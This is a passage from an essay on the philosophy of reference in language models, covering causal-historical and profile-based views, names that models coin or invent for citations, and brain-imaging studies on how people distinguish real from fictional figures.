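Rhee accepts the causal-historical view but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. A chain of uses may connect "Paris" to the French capital, but it does not explain how a model answers one question about that city and another about Paris, Texas. Rhee proposes that a name has a referential profile, an organized set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections that people use to keep talking about the same thing. Training gives a model parts of these profiles, spread across many weights.

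One of Rhee's main examples is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model receives the name as several tokens, but the feature responds to the complete name. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model brought up the bridge in many contexts. Rhee sees this as evidence for a limited kind of reference that models inherit from human language.

The same evidence could exist for a fictional entity. Holmes has a more detailed profile than most real detectives, and strengthening a feature for him could make a model return to the subject of Baker Street just as reliably. A profile may explain how a model stays on one subject, but it does not show that the subject exists. People also correct one another about whether Holmes was real, so an existence marker would be one part of a profile.

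### Names that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald start from the idea that language models resemble libraries or photocopiers, which pass on human writing without having beliefs or intentions. In a photocopied biography of Shakespeare, his name refers to him because it derives from the biographer's use of the name. It would still refer to him if the page had fallen into a faulty photocopier and been copied by accident.

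Models also write sentences that appear in none of their sources. To explain how such sentences can have meaning, Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces one name in a sentence with another. It could turn a sentence about Shakespeare's birth into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words derive from human uses and the program preserves the sentence's structure. They think modern models do something similar by responding to whether their training text is intelligible, since a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish.

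Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond to statistical patterns, not to intelligibility. If everyone had used the same English sentences with completely different meanings, training would have produced the same weights. A defender of the causal-historical view can accept this, because the words would have different histories and so refer to different things, just as "Vulcan" does for the two identical models.

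A name the model made up is a harder problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have copied this reference from its training text.

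Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, so even the things it names are new. They expect models to be able to do this, but they assume it for the sake of argument and do not test it systematically.

They consider whether human intentions could supply the reference of such names:

- **Feedback.** People who rated the model's answers may have given its words a connection to the world. But a model without this training could probably complete the task too.
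- **Developers.** The people who built the model may have intended its words to have meaning. But suppose one team built it for conversation and another built an identical model to measure the probability of sentences. It would be odd if only the first model's text had meaning.
- **The user.** The person who wrote the prompt may have intended the new name to apply to whoever fits the description. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
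- **Readers.** People who read the answer may give the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising explanation, but readers can also interpret marks that the wind has made in sand.

One can also deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, or accept that the model intended it to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald connect the second answer with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives that view some credence should take the example as some evidence that models have intentions.

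The naming of Neptune suggests another explanation. Le Verrier could introduce a name by describing what it stood for, and GPT-4 describes "Marion Starlight" in words that already refer to real events. The name might therefore refer to whoever took part in those events. But a novelist could write the same description of an imaginary revolutionary, and the name would then refer to nobody. Either the user's request or something in the model must therefore settle whether the name is an alias or belongs to a new character.

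To look for the model's contribution, researchers could check whether activations specific to Robespierre are present when the model first writes "Marion Starlight", then replace them with activations for another revolutionary, such as Danton. If the biography changed to fit Danton, the model probably selected a real person before describing him. An existence marker should also be active for an alias of Robespierre, but not for a character in a novel.

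An author made up for a citation is usually a different case. Suppose a model cites a paper on coastal erosion by an Elias Thorne because the name sounds plausible. The history of this use goes back to the model and ends in a block, because the model did not select a person and give him an alias. If a real oceanographer is called Elias Thorne but appears in no text the model has processed, the citation does not refer to him. Kripke similarly argued that finding a real detective who matched the Sherlock Holmes stories by coincidence would not show that Conan Doyle had written about him.

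However, many invented references name real scientists. If the model learned a scientist's name from text about her, its use of the name can refer to her, and the citation then makes a false claim about a real person. By contrast, when someone publishes a software package under a name that models have made up, they start a new history for that name. Earlier uses don't come to refer to the package merely because the spelling matches.

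### Peano, Holmes, Vulcan and the invented author

The next table applies the five views to a model's use of each name.

| View | Peano | Sherlock Holmes | Vulcan | Invented author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal history | refers to the logician | does not refer to a detective | does not refer, despite a long history | does not refer |
| Intention to borrow the name | does not refer, because the model lacks the intention | does not refer | does not refer | does not refer |
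| Function of carrying information | refers if training gave the model's state this function | no detective to carry information about | a state may have a function it cannot perform | no person to carry information about |
| Internalism | the word itself does not refer | the same | the same | the same |
| Referential profile | refers in a derivative way | rich profile but no detective | detailed profile but no planet | very little profile and no person |

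The table simplifies the case of Holmes. Kripke and others think that Conan Doyle created a fictional character, an abstract thing that exists because of the stories. Critics can then refer to this character when they say that Doyle created Holmes in the 1880s. Researchers who ask a model whether Holmes exists should therefore make clear that they mean the detective, who never existed, and not the character.

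### How people distinguish real and fictional figures

People today also know Caesar and Holmes only through texts, images and films. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine an extreme case, a man called Izzy whose only contact with the world since birth has been a screen that shows text and sends his replies. Izzy learns to write and repeats the mistake about Peano. They expect most people to say that his words refer to Peano. If they are right, reference does not require experience of the world beyond text, although Izzy, unlike a model, has a human mind.

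In *Meeting George Bush versus Meeting Cinderella* (2008), Anna Abraham, Yves von Cramon and Ricarda Schubotz studied the separate question of how people represent the difference between real and fictional figures. They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen related to brain activity. Participants read scenarios about real people or fictional characters and judged whether each was possible in the real world.

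Both kinds of scenario activated some of the same brain regions, including parts of the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory. Scenarios about real people produced more activity in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. Other studies had linked these regions to thinking about oneself and remembering personal experiences. Scenarios about fictional characters produced more activity in lateral frontal regions associated with retrieving general knowledge.

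Abraham and von Cramon suspected that the difference came from personal relevance rather than from an existence marker in the brain. In *Reality = Relevance?* (2009), they compared scenarios about participants' friends or family, famous people and fictional characters. Activity in the two regions was highest for friends and family, lower for famous people and lowest for fictional characters.

An existence marker should be the same for friends and famous people, since both exist, and different for fictional characters. The gradual decrease is better evidence for a signal of personal relevance. Similarly, Bielik's activations distinguished famous people from obscure ones, although both groups were real. In both cases, comparing real people with each other showed that the signal tracked something other than existence. The brain may still represent existence in a way that functional MRI can't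 detect, because the method averages over very large numbers of neurons.

Testing people on Caesar and Holmes would allow a closer comparison with language models. Few people have a personal connection to either figure, and experimenters could choose participants who know both about equally well. The experimenters could also ask when participants first read about each figure and whether the source was a novel or a history book. If people remember the source, they could use it to work out whether someone was real, without needing a general marker for things that exist.

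People evidently know that Caesar was real and Holmes was not, even though these studies don't identify an existence marker in the brain. Failing to find such a marker in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model can't make the same distinction.
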